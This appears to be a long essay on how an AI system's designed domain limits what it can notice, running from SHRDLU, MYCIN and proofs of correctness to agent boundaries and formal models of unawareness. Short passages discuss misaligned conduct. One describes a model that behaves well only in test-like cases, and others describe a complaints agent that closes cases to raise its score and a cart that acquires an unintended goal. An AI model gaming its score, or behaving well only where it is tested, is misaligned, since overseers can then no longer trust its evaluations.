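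Other words, such as "own", kept less of their ordinary meaning in SHRDLU. The user could say that the blue pyramid was his, and SHRDLU would store this and use it to answer later questions about what he owned. But nobody in its world could buy, lend or steal a pyramid, so "owning" was just a label that the user attached to objects.

Winograd acknowledged such limits from the start. One of his examples is the sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" means the table if the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, and the bottle if he has asked for the furniture polish. To work this out, a listener has to know about tools, polish and broken glass, and about why people ask for things.

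The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that more micro-worlds would not supply this knowledge. In a 1988 essay, reprinted in Informatica's *Mind &lt;&gt; Computer* (1995), they distinguish a universe, a set of related facts, from a world, an organised body of objects, purposes, skills and practices. Business and the theatre are worlds. They make sense only against a background of concerns that all people share, so a programmer cannot build them separately and then join them to reproduce everyday life.

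For example, a programmer might write one micro-world for shops, with goods, prices and change, and another for birthday parties, with guests, cake and presents. Combining the two would still leave out the custom of taking the price tag off a present. The programmer could add a rule for this, but only if they already knew the custom, and there are countless other customs like it.

The Dreyfuses accept that physicists build up theories from simple, isolated systems, but they argue that everyday life can't be taken apart in the same way. They rely partly on the philosophers Heidegger and Wittgenstein, who held the same view, and partly on the failure of several schemes for representing common sense. Those failures are good evidence against the schemes researchers had tried, but weaker evidence that no scheme could work.

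Language models now easily handle sentences like the one about the Coke bottle. They learned from huge amounts of text, not by joining micro-worlds, so their success doesn't refute this objection. But it is evidence against another of the Dreyfuses' suggestions, that a neural network would need a human-like body and human needs to learn to make the associations people make.

### Blindness and the programmer's choices

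Winograd came to side with the critics. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Winograd and Flores (1986) argue that a programmer has to decide in advance which objects, properties and relations will exist for a program, and that the program can then work only within those choices. They call this limit "blindness". Following Heidegger, they add that people also interpret everything against background assumptions that no one can make fully explicit. If so, programmers cannot remove the limit by writing down everything they take for granted.

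In one of the book's examples, a person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the aubergine. This is true but useless to someone who is thirsty. A programmer could define "water" as "water that someone can drink", but that definition would fail a person who wanted to know whether damp might spoil something in the refrigerator.

John McCarthy, who had worked on the frame problem, sided with the tradition the book attacks, which treats reasoning as symbolic calculation. In *Winograd's vagueness* (McCarthy, 1986), a reply to Winograd, he wrote that he would have defended this tradition if Winograd had bothered to present some of the book's attack on it. But he liked the refrigerator question and conceded that some of the book's examples were hard for the formal methods of the time. He thought they might require a formal treatment of context, so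 for him blindness was a research problem that logicians might solve.

Winograd's essay *Thinking Machines: Can There Be? Are We?*, reprinted in Informatica, applies the criticism to expert systems. These programs follow many if-then rules that engineers collect from specialists, and the engineers sometimes fail to anticipate a situation. For example, someone writing rules for cleaning up acid spills may not think of rain coming through the roof or a mislabeled bottle. Another rule can cover the situation once somebody has thought of it.

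An automated system's blindness is hard to repair because it lies in the terms of the system's rules. A doctor who asks "Is the patient eating?" may mean at this moment if he is about to examine her, or during the past day if she has anorexia. If she has just had surgery, he may mean whether she has taken any food by mouth. A nurse usually knows which he means, but a rule that begins "if the patient is eating" needs one fixed meaning. Programmers can replace "eating" with narrower terms or add rules for choosing between meanings, but people have to interpret those terms and rules too.

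McCarthy (1996) gives a medical example with higher stakes. MYCIN, an expert system that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for bacterial infections. If a user told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of fluid loss from the cholera long before that.

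MYCIN's designers narrowed its domain on the assumption that its users would know the rest of medicine. They built it to choose a drug that would kill the bacteria, and its choice was reasonable, but they did not build it to keep the patient alive in the meantime. McCarthy notes that a doctor would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. The advice was therefore fairly safe for a doctor, but a relative who took it for a complete treatment might let the patient die.

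### What a proof of correctness proves

Smith (1985) explains in *The Limits of Correctness* why a mathematical proof, though it can cover every case at once, doesn't protect against omissions that tests would miss. He starts with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officials who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

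The system's designers had not predicted reflections from the moon. Smith asks whether a proof that the software was correct would have prevented the alarm. His argument that it would not runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer acts on representations, which its designers formulate in terms of a model of the world.
2. Every model leaves things out, because one that included everything would be too complex to use.
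3. Designers formulate the specification, a formal description of what the program should achieve, in terms of the same model.
4. A proof of correctness establishes that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification.
5. The proof therefore compares two descriptions and does not establish that the model fits the world.
6. The computer's actions take place in the world, so a program with a flawless proof can still fail if the model omits something that matters.

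Suppose the specification for Thule had been to raise the alarm whenever a strong echo came from above the horizon. Mathematicians could have proved that the program always did so, but it would still have raised the alarm at moonrise, as the specification required. Smith proposes that computer scientists call such results "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

A specification can also fail to express what its designers want, even in arithmetic. Smith imagines a program that must split a number C into two factors, specified as A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which is allowed but useless. If the designers then rule out 1 as a factor, the program could still return −1 and −14.

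Physical things are even harder to specify. A buyer might ask for a refrigerator that stays between 3 and 6 °C, uses no more than 200 watts and costs less than $100 to make. Smith points out that a cold plastic bag might qualify, as might a refrigerator that fires projectiles when someone opens the door. The specification is also too strict, because a good refrigerator will get warmer than 6 °C if its owner runs a toaster inside it. The buyer would also have to describe proper use, and so model part of the kitchen.

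Some of Smith's worries are out of date. He reported that researchers could verify programs of up to several hundred lines, but they have since verified seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. Verification specialists readily agree, though, that a longer proof is still a proof about a model. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that proving theorems about the real world means proving them about mathematical models of it. Partial models can still be very good for a given purpose. Paulson points out that Newton's laws can't explain an electron or a black hole but are accurate enough to land a man on the moon.

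Smith himself considers proofs useful because they force designers to state their model explicitly, and because designers find many bugs while trying to construct them. But proofs help less if the requirements are wrong. The blogger egdaylight quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson as saying that unsafe requirements cause virtually all accidents involving software. If she is right, proving that a program meets its requirements does not address the main cause of these accidents.

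Smith makes the same objection to simulation. Programmers build a simulator from a model, so in his view it can't test whether the model fits the world. This is a little too strong, because a second team may include something the first forgot, or may use recordings from real roads. But the simulator will contain a rising moon only if somebody puts one in or a recording includes one. Smith therefore thinks a proof can supplement experience in the place where a system will work, but not replace it. A missile defence system could get that experience in full only in a nuclear war. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, also notes that engineers discovered some of the subtler failures only through experience.

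### Measurable stand-ins

Smith also shows how a specification can drift away from what people want. People want peace. The president thinks this requires a strong defence, and the Defense Department thinks a strong defence requires nuclear weapons. The weapons designers then ask for a system to monitor radar, a computer company has to respond to six radar patterns, and a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four on a wire. Anyone with a voltmeter can test whether a circuit distinguishes these voltages, though nobody can test whether it promotes peace.

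Designers also use stand-ins for what a system should perceive. Some traffic lights detect waiting vehicles with metal detectors under the road. Metal is a good stand-in for a car, but Smith notes that bicycles often contain too little iron to set off the detectors. An engineer who tested the detectors only with cars could report excellent results even though they often failed to detect cyclists waiting at a red light.

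People whose work a program evaluates may start working towards the measures it uses as stand-ins for quality. In *Thinking Machines*, Winograd discusses medical expert systems that assess doctors. Such a program might record whether a doctor ordered the right test but not whether she explained the result. Winograd expects doctors whose pay or promotion depends on the program to adapt their practice to it. He gives no measurements of the effect, but it is plausible, since a doctor with ten minutes for each patient has less time for explanations if she spends more time on what the program records.

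Despite these problems, designers need stand-ins. If a hospital wants to compare a thousand doctors, or to know whether new software has improved their work, it has to count something.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Designers also need to know how people do the job that a system will join or replace. They often learn this from managers and written procedures, which describe what safety researchers call "work as imagined." The researchers use "work as done" for what people actually do, including their shortcuts and interruptions.

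*Defining the operating environment*, the SAM demonstrator project's guidance for designers of medical AI, recommends starting from how work is actually done. Its example is an autonomous infusion pump, which delivers drugs or fluids into a patient's body and needs a nurse if the patient unexpectedly gets worse. The designers plan for the nurse to come when an alarm sounds, but she may be lifting another patient, or may have heard so many false alarms that she finishes what she is doing first. The guidance therefore recommends finding out what else people might be doing when the system needs them, and covering emergencies and maintenance as well as routine use.

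The guidance suggests two methods for this. Hierarchical task analysis breaks a goal into subgoals and steps, and records the order in which people carry them out. The functional resonance analysis method examines how much each activity varies and how the variations interact. For example, a late delivery from the pharmacy and a slow change of shift may each be harmless alone, but together they could leave the pump empty. Both methods still require judgement. In a task analysis, the analyst stops dividing a step when further detail seems unnecessary, and may miss important detail at the next level down.

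In another false alarm that Smith describes, an operator mistakenly loaded a training tape, which held a simulated full-scale Soviet attack, onto a spare computer. The main computer then developed a problem, and the spare automatically took over. For some tense moments, the simulation passed for a real attack. A proof that the warning software processed its data correctly would not have helped, because the software received the wrong data.

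Designers can avoid having to predict people by specifying only how the system will respond to what its operators do. Smith thinks this leads them to specify internal actions, such as raising the voltage on a line by three volts, when people care that the system launches a missile only if an attack is real.

### The case for narrowing

None of these critics thinks designers could avoid drawing a boundary. Smith says people who ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed by complexity to act. Minsky and Papert defended narrow problems as the best way to begin a science, because researchers who understand a few problems thoroughly discover difficulties they would miss by speculating in general terms. Winograd's career supports them to some extent, since he learned a good deal about what language requires by building a program that did not meet those requirements.

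A narrow domain also makes some omissions easy to detect. When a user first typed the word "steeple", SHRDLU immediately replied that it didn't know the word, because it wasn't in the program's fixed dictionary. This works only if the missing thing reaches the program as an unfamiliar symbol, so it wouldn't help a program detect a wet floor that its designers had left out of the domain.

Rules also work well for stable tasks. *Thinking Machines* compares expert systems to bureaucracies, which are rigid with unusual cases but fast, precise and predictable with the kinds that recur. Smith, borrowing a term from Winograd, says that models have the best chance in "systematic domains", where the relevant objects and relationships are clear and regular. His examples include warehouse inventories and the flight paths of planes approaching an airport. But he adds that people still work alongside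 the computers that land planes, because unforeseeable things happen.

The strongest argument for narrowing the domain is safety. A lift can't recognise a person in its path and doesn't need to, because the shaft keeps people out and the lift won't move while its doors are open. Many factory robots work inside a cage and stop when someone opens the gate. A switch on the gate may be such a robot's only way of detecting people. Engineers can test that switch thousands of times, whereas a robot that worked among people would have to detect them in every posture and in any light.

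The cage makes the robot safe by keeping its surroundings as simple as its software assumes. At Thule, and with MYCIN, people provided the safety by checking the output against what they knew before anyone acted on it. When Smith was writing, there were proposals for computers that would make launch decisions within seconds, which would have left no time for anyone to consider whether the radar had detected the moon. A cage can also fail if workers tape down the gate switch to save time, because the robot will then keep moving with someone inside.

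## Whether general-purpose AI models escape a designer's domain

A robot in a cage needs to know almost nothing about people, but developers train a general-purpose model on a large share of what people have written. Others then use the model for tasks its developers never listed. Such a model can explain that carts skid on water, oil, floor polish and loose packaging, even though its developers wrote no category for any of these.

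Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how the training works. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the main stage of training, on trillions of words, it learns to estimate how likely each possible next token is, given the ones before it:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a text. After "To be or not to", for example, it should give "be" the highest probability. They then train it further on sample answers and people's rankings of its replies, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing the text.

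Suppose the warehouse's owners let a general-purpose model drive the cart but give it only the cart's readings of position, battery charge and obstacle distance. The model has learned how water affects braking, but it can't distinguish a wet aisle from a dry one until the cart brakes. After an unusually long stop, it could use what it has learned about water to identify a wet floor as a possible cause, even if nobody had listed wetness as something to consider. It could then send a worker a request to check the aisle, if somebody had given it a way to do so.

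### What still bounds an agent

A model works as an agent when it can use tools. At each step it either calls a tool or writes a reply, and the result becomes part of the input for the next step. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, which have broadly useful tools for an open-ended set of tasks, from domain-specific agents, which have only the tools for a fixed job. An airline's agent might be able to look up tickets and issue refunds but not access the internet.

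The same model can power both kinds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one model that fills in forms, updates customer records, analyses scientific data, builds websites and tests software. What it can do in a particular job depends on the choices of several people, who often don't consult one another. Suppose the warehouse's owners use a general-purpose model to answer customers' complaints.

| Bound | Who usually sets it | The complaints agent |
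|---|---|---|
| Training data | Model developer | A great deal about warehouses, nothing about this one |
| Input types | Model developer and deployer | Text and photographs |
| Context, the material in front of it | Deployer and user | The customer's messages and order, but no maintenance log |
| Tools | Deployer | Can look up orders and send refunds, but not call a plumber |
| Permissions | Deployer | Refunds of up to £50 without approval |
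| Instructions | Developer, deployer and user | "Answer every complaint within an hour" |
| Test of success | Developer during training, deployer afterwards | Share of complaints closed within the hour |

A customer sends a photograph of a box with a brown tidemark along the bottom. The agent can recognise water damage, and it might suspect a leak if it can see similar photographs from two other customers. The cart's software could never have done either. But the agent can't check the maintenance log or alert anyone in the building. It can refund the customer and close the complaint, which improves its score. The owners could easily give it the log and a way to message the safety manager, but first they would have to realise that complaints can reveal problems on the floor.

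Some engineers draw such boundaries deliberately. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) uses the term "designed domain" for the context and knowledge that an organisation supplies to keep an agent within its rules. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which each agent has a role, receives only the part of the system's state that belongs to that role, and has no channel for messages from other agents. A language model or a person typing decisions at a terminal can fill a role, and the person would know no more about the rest of the system than the model does. The limit therefore comes from the role and not from the intelligence of whoever fills it, although a person could leave the terminal and look at the warehouse.

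### Operational design domains for agents

A general-purpose model has no single operational design domain (ODD), because the boundary differs from one deployment to the next. Khlaaf (2023) argued in *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* that this made the risks of such models intractable to evaluate, because the models have too many possible applications. Khlaaf wanted a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model, much as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. The proposed taxonomy replaces the roads and weather of a driving ODD with the area of application, the people involved, the interfaces through which harm could spread, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets such as data and money.

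Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, define an ODD for agents based on language models. If W is the set of all world states the agent could reach, its ODD is a certified subset of W. The definition covers physical conditions, the state of the sensors, and context such as the time of day, as vehicle engineers' definitions do. It adds governance, meaning who has authorised what, and social norms such as privacy. Inside the ODD, the agent also has an "autonomy envelope":

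E = (L, Π, H)

L is the system's level of autonomy, Π is the set of actions and tools it may use, and H is the longest it may run before a checkpoint. The envelope can shrink when conditions get worse.

Their example is a care robot told to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if they need it and not disturb anyone's rest. The first layer of software checks the plan against the instructions and the rules. The second then estimates the state of the building and decides whether the robot may act there. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim, so the robot may use it only below a set speed. A third layer supervises the robot as it moves.

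Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single safeguard is enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. They are right that a filter on the model's written plan can't detect that a corridor is dark. But the check on the building relies on an estimate of physical conditions, and if the designers didn't include water on the floor among those conditions, the software will approve a trip down a wet corridor. The model that wrote the plan may have learned that wet floors are dangerous, but the check doesn't use that information.

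The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends that ordinary companies write a profile of each agent's capabilities and authorisations, which turns company policy into a mandate for one deployment. *Auditable LLM Autonomy for Operational Decision-Making* (Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou, 2026) points out that studies of agents tend to emphasise whether the agent finished its task and underreport which tools it was allowed to use and how the result was verified. Without those details, readers can't tell how large the agent's domain was.

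### The argument that algorithms stay in small worlds

People can loosen most of these bounds by adding a camera, a tool or a permission. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that an algorithm would remain in a small world however much people loosened them. Their argument does not depend on the agent's size, as the big world hypothesis does. It runs roughly as follows:

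1. An algorithm runs inside a predefined formal ontology, a fixed framework of symbols, operations and data formats that comes from outside.
2. Every problem inside such a framework is already well defined.
3. Most problems in the open world are ill-defined, so an agent has to work out what is relevant before it can solve them.
4. No formal procedure can completely capture how to do this.
5. Algorithms therefore cannot do it by themselves, and stay in small worlds.

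They give three reasons for the fourth step. Nobody can list in advance every feature of the world that might matter. The features that do matter share no property, since a puddle, a birthday and a smell of gas can each be decisive in some situation. And if an agent treats deciding where to look as a search problem, it has to decide where to search for that answer, which is another search problem, and so on without end.

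Jaeger and colleagues argue that living things avoid this regress because they have to keep themselves alive, whereas an algorithm has nothing at stake. That need gives organisms goals of their own, and a thing is relevant to an organism if it helps or hinders those goals.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies similar reasoning to language models. He argues that a model has "only one frame", however large its training set, and that the patterns it finds were already in the data. Like the OECD, he says the model's goals come from people.

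The argument's premise is true of the machine's symbols, but not obviously true of what they represent. English has had the same 26 letters for centuries, and people have used them to write about new subjects such as antibiotics and black holes. A fixed vocabulary of tokens need not limit a model's subject matter either. Millière and Buckner describe a "redescription fallacy", the inference that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does.

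In an experiment that used the board game Othello as a modern micro-world, researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, only on transcripts of moves. Simple classifiers could then read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When researchers changed this activity to show a different piece on one square, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. It had therefore learned a map of the board, which researchers had never given it, and used that map to predict moves. Later research suggested that the map was untidy because the network relied on many local rules, some of them in conflict, instead of one consistent method.

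The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* objects that Othello is a special case, because the moves determine the whole state of the board, whereas a description in words may not determine the state of a room. This is a fair warning about models trained on text, but it concerns the information they receive, which a camera can add to, and not whether they are algorithms. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports a more general weakness. Researchers at MIT and Harvard found that, in the examples they studied, predictive models mostly could not apply knowledge from one domain to a slightly different one. This counts against those models but doesn't show that no algorithm could do better.

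Jaeger's claim that the patterns were already in the data fits AlphaZero poorly, because AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go at championship level from games against itself. Its developers reported that it improved as they removed human input. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use AlphaZero to argue that the old view that algorithms yield only what people build or feed into them is "increasingly out of date". AlphaZero developed its own way to judge a position, but its developers still fixed its domain and goal by giving it the rules and the definition of a win.

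The argument is weakest where it moves from "no procedure captures this completely" to "algorithms cannot do it". Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, yet existing software answers the question correctly for many real programs. People don't recognise everything relevant either. Uber's engineers, for example, did not assign a goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. Jaeger and colleagues allow that algorithms can partly mimic the process. If the mimicry became as reliable as a person's judgement, the warehouse's owners would have little reason to care about what it still missed.

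The regress is also less of an obstacle for a system that learns. Most language models use attention, which updates the model's representation of each token with information from the others, drawing more on those that are relevant in context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". The model learned to do this as training adjusted its weights to improve its predictions, without a programmer writing a theory of relevance. Evolution shaped what animals notice in a somewhat similar way.

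Jaeger and colleagues could reply that training improves the weights only by a standard that people chose, which is a stronger argument. Chai and Railton agree that people still specify most of an agent's end goals and leave it to form subgoals and plans. They see this as a fact about present systems, since agency doesn't by definition require goals to come from outside. Jaeger and colleagues think it is permanent, because no machine has to keep itself alive. But they don't show that only a need to survive could produce goals that nobody chose, and the cart that learned to seek the north wall acquired such a goal by accident.

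### Closed problems and open work

In a 2023 paper, Jaeger also made claims that later results can test. He wrote that algorithms could not use common sense, set their own goals, deal with ill-defined situations, or create new representations of what they know, and he saw no realistic prospect of their gaining these abilities soon.

Judging the recent evidence is easier if we know how much of each task people had already defined. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) distinguish solving a problem within a given frame from changing the frame. A frame includes the concepts available, the solutions allowed and the test of success. They observe that AI has advanced fastest where answers can be checked automatically and with little effort.

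Mathematics is the clearest case. Contraptions' *the curiously playable universe* explains that Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, turns mathematics into something like a game, with states, moves and a small program that verifies the finished proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof, with a Lean version, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. In December Anthropic posted a paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that proof checkers accepted a formal version of the proof.

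These problems were closed in the sense that mathematicians had stated the questions and agreed what would count as an answer, though not how to reach it. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. That is hard to reconcile with Jaeger's view that algorithms cannot create new representations, unless "new" means outside mathematics.

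Cao and Yang set a more exact standard. A new concept has to shorten the solutions to a family of problems by more than the length of its own definition, and it has to make it possible to find some solutions that were previously unreachable. Suppose a program builds solutions from ten instructions and has time to try two million combinations. It can try every solution of up to six steps, but not the trillion solutions of twelve. Then it gets an eleventh instruction that does the work of a common six-step routine. Twenty problems that each needed the routine once had solutions totaling 120 steps. Those solutions now total 20 steps, plus six to define the instruction. A problem that needs the routine twice used to take twelve steps, too many for the program to search. Its solution now takes two, and there are only 121 two-step combinations to try.

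DreamCoder, an earlier program, did something similar when it turned recurring pieces of its solutions into new functions and used them on later tasks. Cao and Yang point out that people still supplied its tasks and its test of success. They think deciding which concepts to keep is a harder problem, because a concept may be most useful for questions nobody has asked yet. A proof checker can confirm that the new construction works in its proof, but not that it will be useful elsewhere, which mathematicians will find out by trying it on other problems.

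Current models can handle some ill-defined situations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim. The games' designers still set those rules and decided what counts as winning, even though they didn't tell the player.

Paid work is less closed. A client's brief still specifies what the agent should make, but no program can check whether the result is good. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is a very large rise in thirteen months, but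 even the best model fell short of the professional on more than half the projects.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which is even more open-ended. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. Epoch instead used tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the models to the standards it expects of people. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65 per cent.

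The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

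Trouble picking out key findings is a failure to recognise what is relevant, so such trouble is the best recent evidence for Jaeger and colleagues. But they claim a difference in kind, and an average of 82 per cent looks like a difference of degree. If the October and November tasks were equally hard, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in a few weeks.

Some informal evidence also comes from requests that leave almost everything to the model. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes how the academic Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to do the most impressive thing it could, and later to carry out original academic research, which Mowshowitz considered interesting and useful. Mollick still started the work, and he and his readers judged it, as someone must in any test of an AI system. Benchmarks can therefore measure how well a model works within a frame or uncovers a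 hidden one, but they are poor at measuring whether it would recognise unprompted that a frame was wrong.

### Whether trained values carry over

A model's knowledge may cover far more situations than its values do. Like the cart that learned to drive north, a model that behaves well in the situations its developers chose for training may pursue a different goal in other situations.

Anthropic has found that some of this training improves behaviour in situations very different from those it covered. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. One model was trained to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. The test tempted the model itself, which is quite different from advising someone else, so the model had learned more than how to handle one kind of scene. Training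 on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well, improving the model's test score but not its behaviour in separate audits. One possible reason is that, when all the training cases resemble the test, a model that behaves well only in such cases earns the same reward as one that behaves well in general. Advice and stories have little in common with the test except the reasons for acting well, which may make the broader lesson easier to learn. The experiments fit this explanation but don't establish it.

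The success isn't typical. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He wrote this seven months after the experiments on advice, so those results had evidently not solved the general problem.

To test whether the complaints agent cares about the people in the warehouse or has only learned to be courteous to customers, its owners could give it a way to contact the safety manager, leave leaks out of its instructions, and send it three photographs of wet boxes. More of the usual complaints wouldn't settle the question, because either kind of model would answer them the same way.

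## Why a system cannot see what its domain leaves out

The complaints agent could suspect a leak when it saw photographs of wet boxes because it had learned about leaks in training. A simpler system has only the explanations its designers listed. If the true cause isn't on the list, the system will choose a wrong one, and more evidence can make it more confident in that choice.

### Uncertainty and unawareness

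Someone who hears that there is a 30 per cent chance of rain is uncertain about rain, but has the possibility in mind and can give it a probability. Someone unaware of a possibility doesn't have it in mind, so they give it no probability, not even zero. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a person who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the planned driveway. They don't know about the problem, and don't know that they don't know. In the same sense, a doctor fifty years earlier was unaware of AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know, but the question would have put the possibility in her mind.

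Suppose the warehouse cart has software that works out why it slips when it brakes. The software considers only two possibilities, a worn wheel and a sound wheel. It starts with a probability of 0.1 for a worn wheel. It expects a worn wheel to slip on half of all brakings and a sound one on 1 in 100. The cart then slips because the floor is wet. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives

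P(worn, after one slip) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

P(worn, after two slips) = (0.1 × 0.5²) / (0.1 × 0.5² + 0.9 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.996

The software's arithmetic is correct, but the wheel is not worn. Each slip is 50 times as likely with a worn wheel as with a sound one, so each slip multiplies the odds of a worn wheel by 50. Even if the staff fitted a new wheel and the software gave it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worn, three more slips on the same wet floor would raise that chance to 99 per cent.

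Bayes' rule can only move probability among the possibilities it starts with. Suppose the designers had also listed a wet floor as a separate cause, with a starting probability of 2 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of a slip if the floor was wet. The probability of a wet floor would have risen to 39 per cent after two slips and 79 per cent after five.

Designers could instead add a catch-all explanation, "something else", with a low starting probability such as 0.01. But they would also have to decide how likely the cart is to slip when something else is wrong, and they have no basis for choosing that probability. If they choose 0.5, the same as for a worn wheel, slips will not help distinguish the two explanations. If they choose 0.9, four slips in a row will make "something else" the leading explanation, even if the real cause is a worn wheel.

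### Why standard models of knowledge rule out unawareness

Dekel and his colleagues proved that the usual model of knowledge in economics cannot represent unawareness. The model starts from a set Ω of states, each a complete description of how things might be. An event E, such as "the floor is wet", is the set of states in which it is true. In each state the agent considers certain states possible, and it knows E if E is true in all of them.

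K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, and U(E) is the set in which it is unaware of E. ¬ means "not", so ¬K(E) is the set of states in which the agent doesn't know E. The proof needs four assumptions.

| Assumption | In symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) and U(E) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(E)) | An agent that is unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E |
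| KU introspection | K(U(E)) = ∅ | An agent never knows that it is unaware of the specific event E |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E |
| Necessitation | K(Ω) = Ω | An agent always knows whatever is true in every state, such as "the floor is wet or it isn't" |

The proof takes four steps:

1. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), by AU introspection.
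2. U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))), by plausibility, applied to the event U(E).
3. ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω), because K(U(E)) is empty by KU introspection, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω.
4. ¬K(Ω) = ∅, by necessitation.

U(E) is therefore empty for every event E, which means that the agent is never unaware of anything.

An example with Sherlock Holmes and Watson illustrates the conflict. A dog barks if a man breaks in, and a cat howls if a strange dog does. One night both are silent. Holmes infers that nobody came in, but Watson doesn't notice the silence and still considers all three states possible (a man came in, a dog came in, or neither did). He seems unaware of something, and on a natural definition, he is unaware of a human intruder only in the quiet state. But then "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same set of states as "there was no intruder", and he is aware of that event, so in the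 model he is aware of exactly what he is unaware of.

Dropping necessitation, the assumption that an agent knows everything that is true in all states, doesn't help much. Dekel and colleagues prove that if the agent still knows whatever follows from an event it knows, then being unaware of even one thing means it knows nothing at all. A cart that was unaware of water would not even know its own battery charge.

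They trace the problem to the use of each state as both the modeller's and the agent's description of how the world might be. If the modeller's description includes water, the agent's does too.

*A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) disputes the second half of plausibility, which the theorem's proof needs to get past its second step. Philosophers also disagree about whether the theorem applies to every sense of the word "aware".

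### Models that allow unawareness

The 1998 paper sketches a possible solution that gives the agent its own, less complete states. In these states, a statement about something the agent is unaware of is neither true nor false.

In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) modeled unawareness with several separate state spaces, some of which can describe more than others. For the cart, a lower space might contain two states, "worn wheel" and "sound wheel". A higher space would contain four, because it also describes the floor as wet or dry. Removing the description of the floor from a higher state gives the matching lower one. When the truth is "sound wheel, wet floor", the cart considers only the lower states possible. Those states can't describe the floor, so "the floor is wet" is neither true nor false in them.

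This blocks the third step of the proof. In the standard model, the negation of an impossible event is all of Ω, but in the layered model, the negation of an impossible statement about water covers only the states that can describe water. The cart doesn't consider any of those states possible, so it can fail to know even a trivial truth about water. The model also allows several agents, so an engineer who knows about wet floors can reason about a cart that doesn't.

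The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø asked what an agent should believe after it becomes aware of something new. Ordinary Bayesian updating rules possibilities out. Karni and Vierø's "reverse Bayesianism" adds them, and requires the old possibilities to keep their relative probabilities:

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

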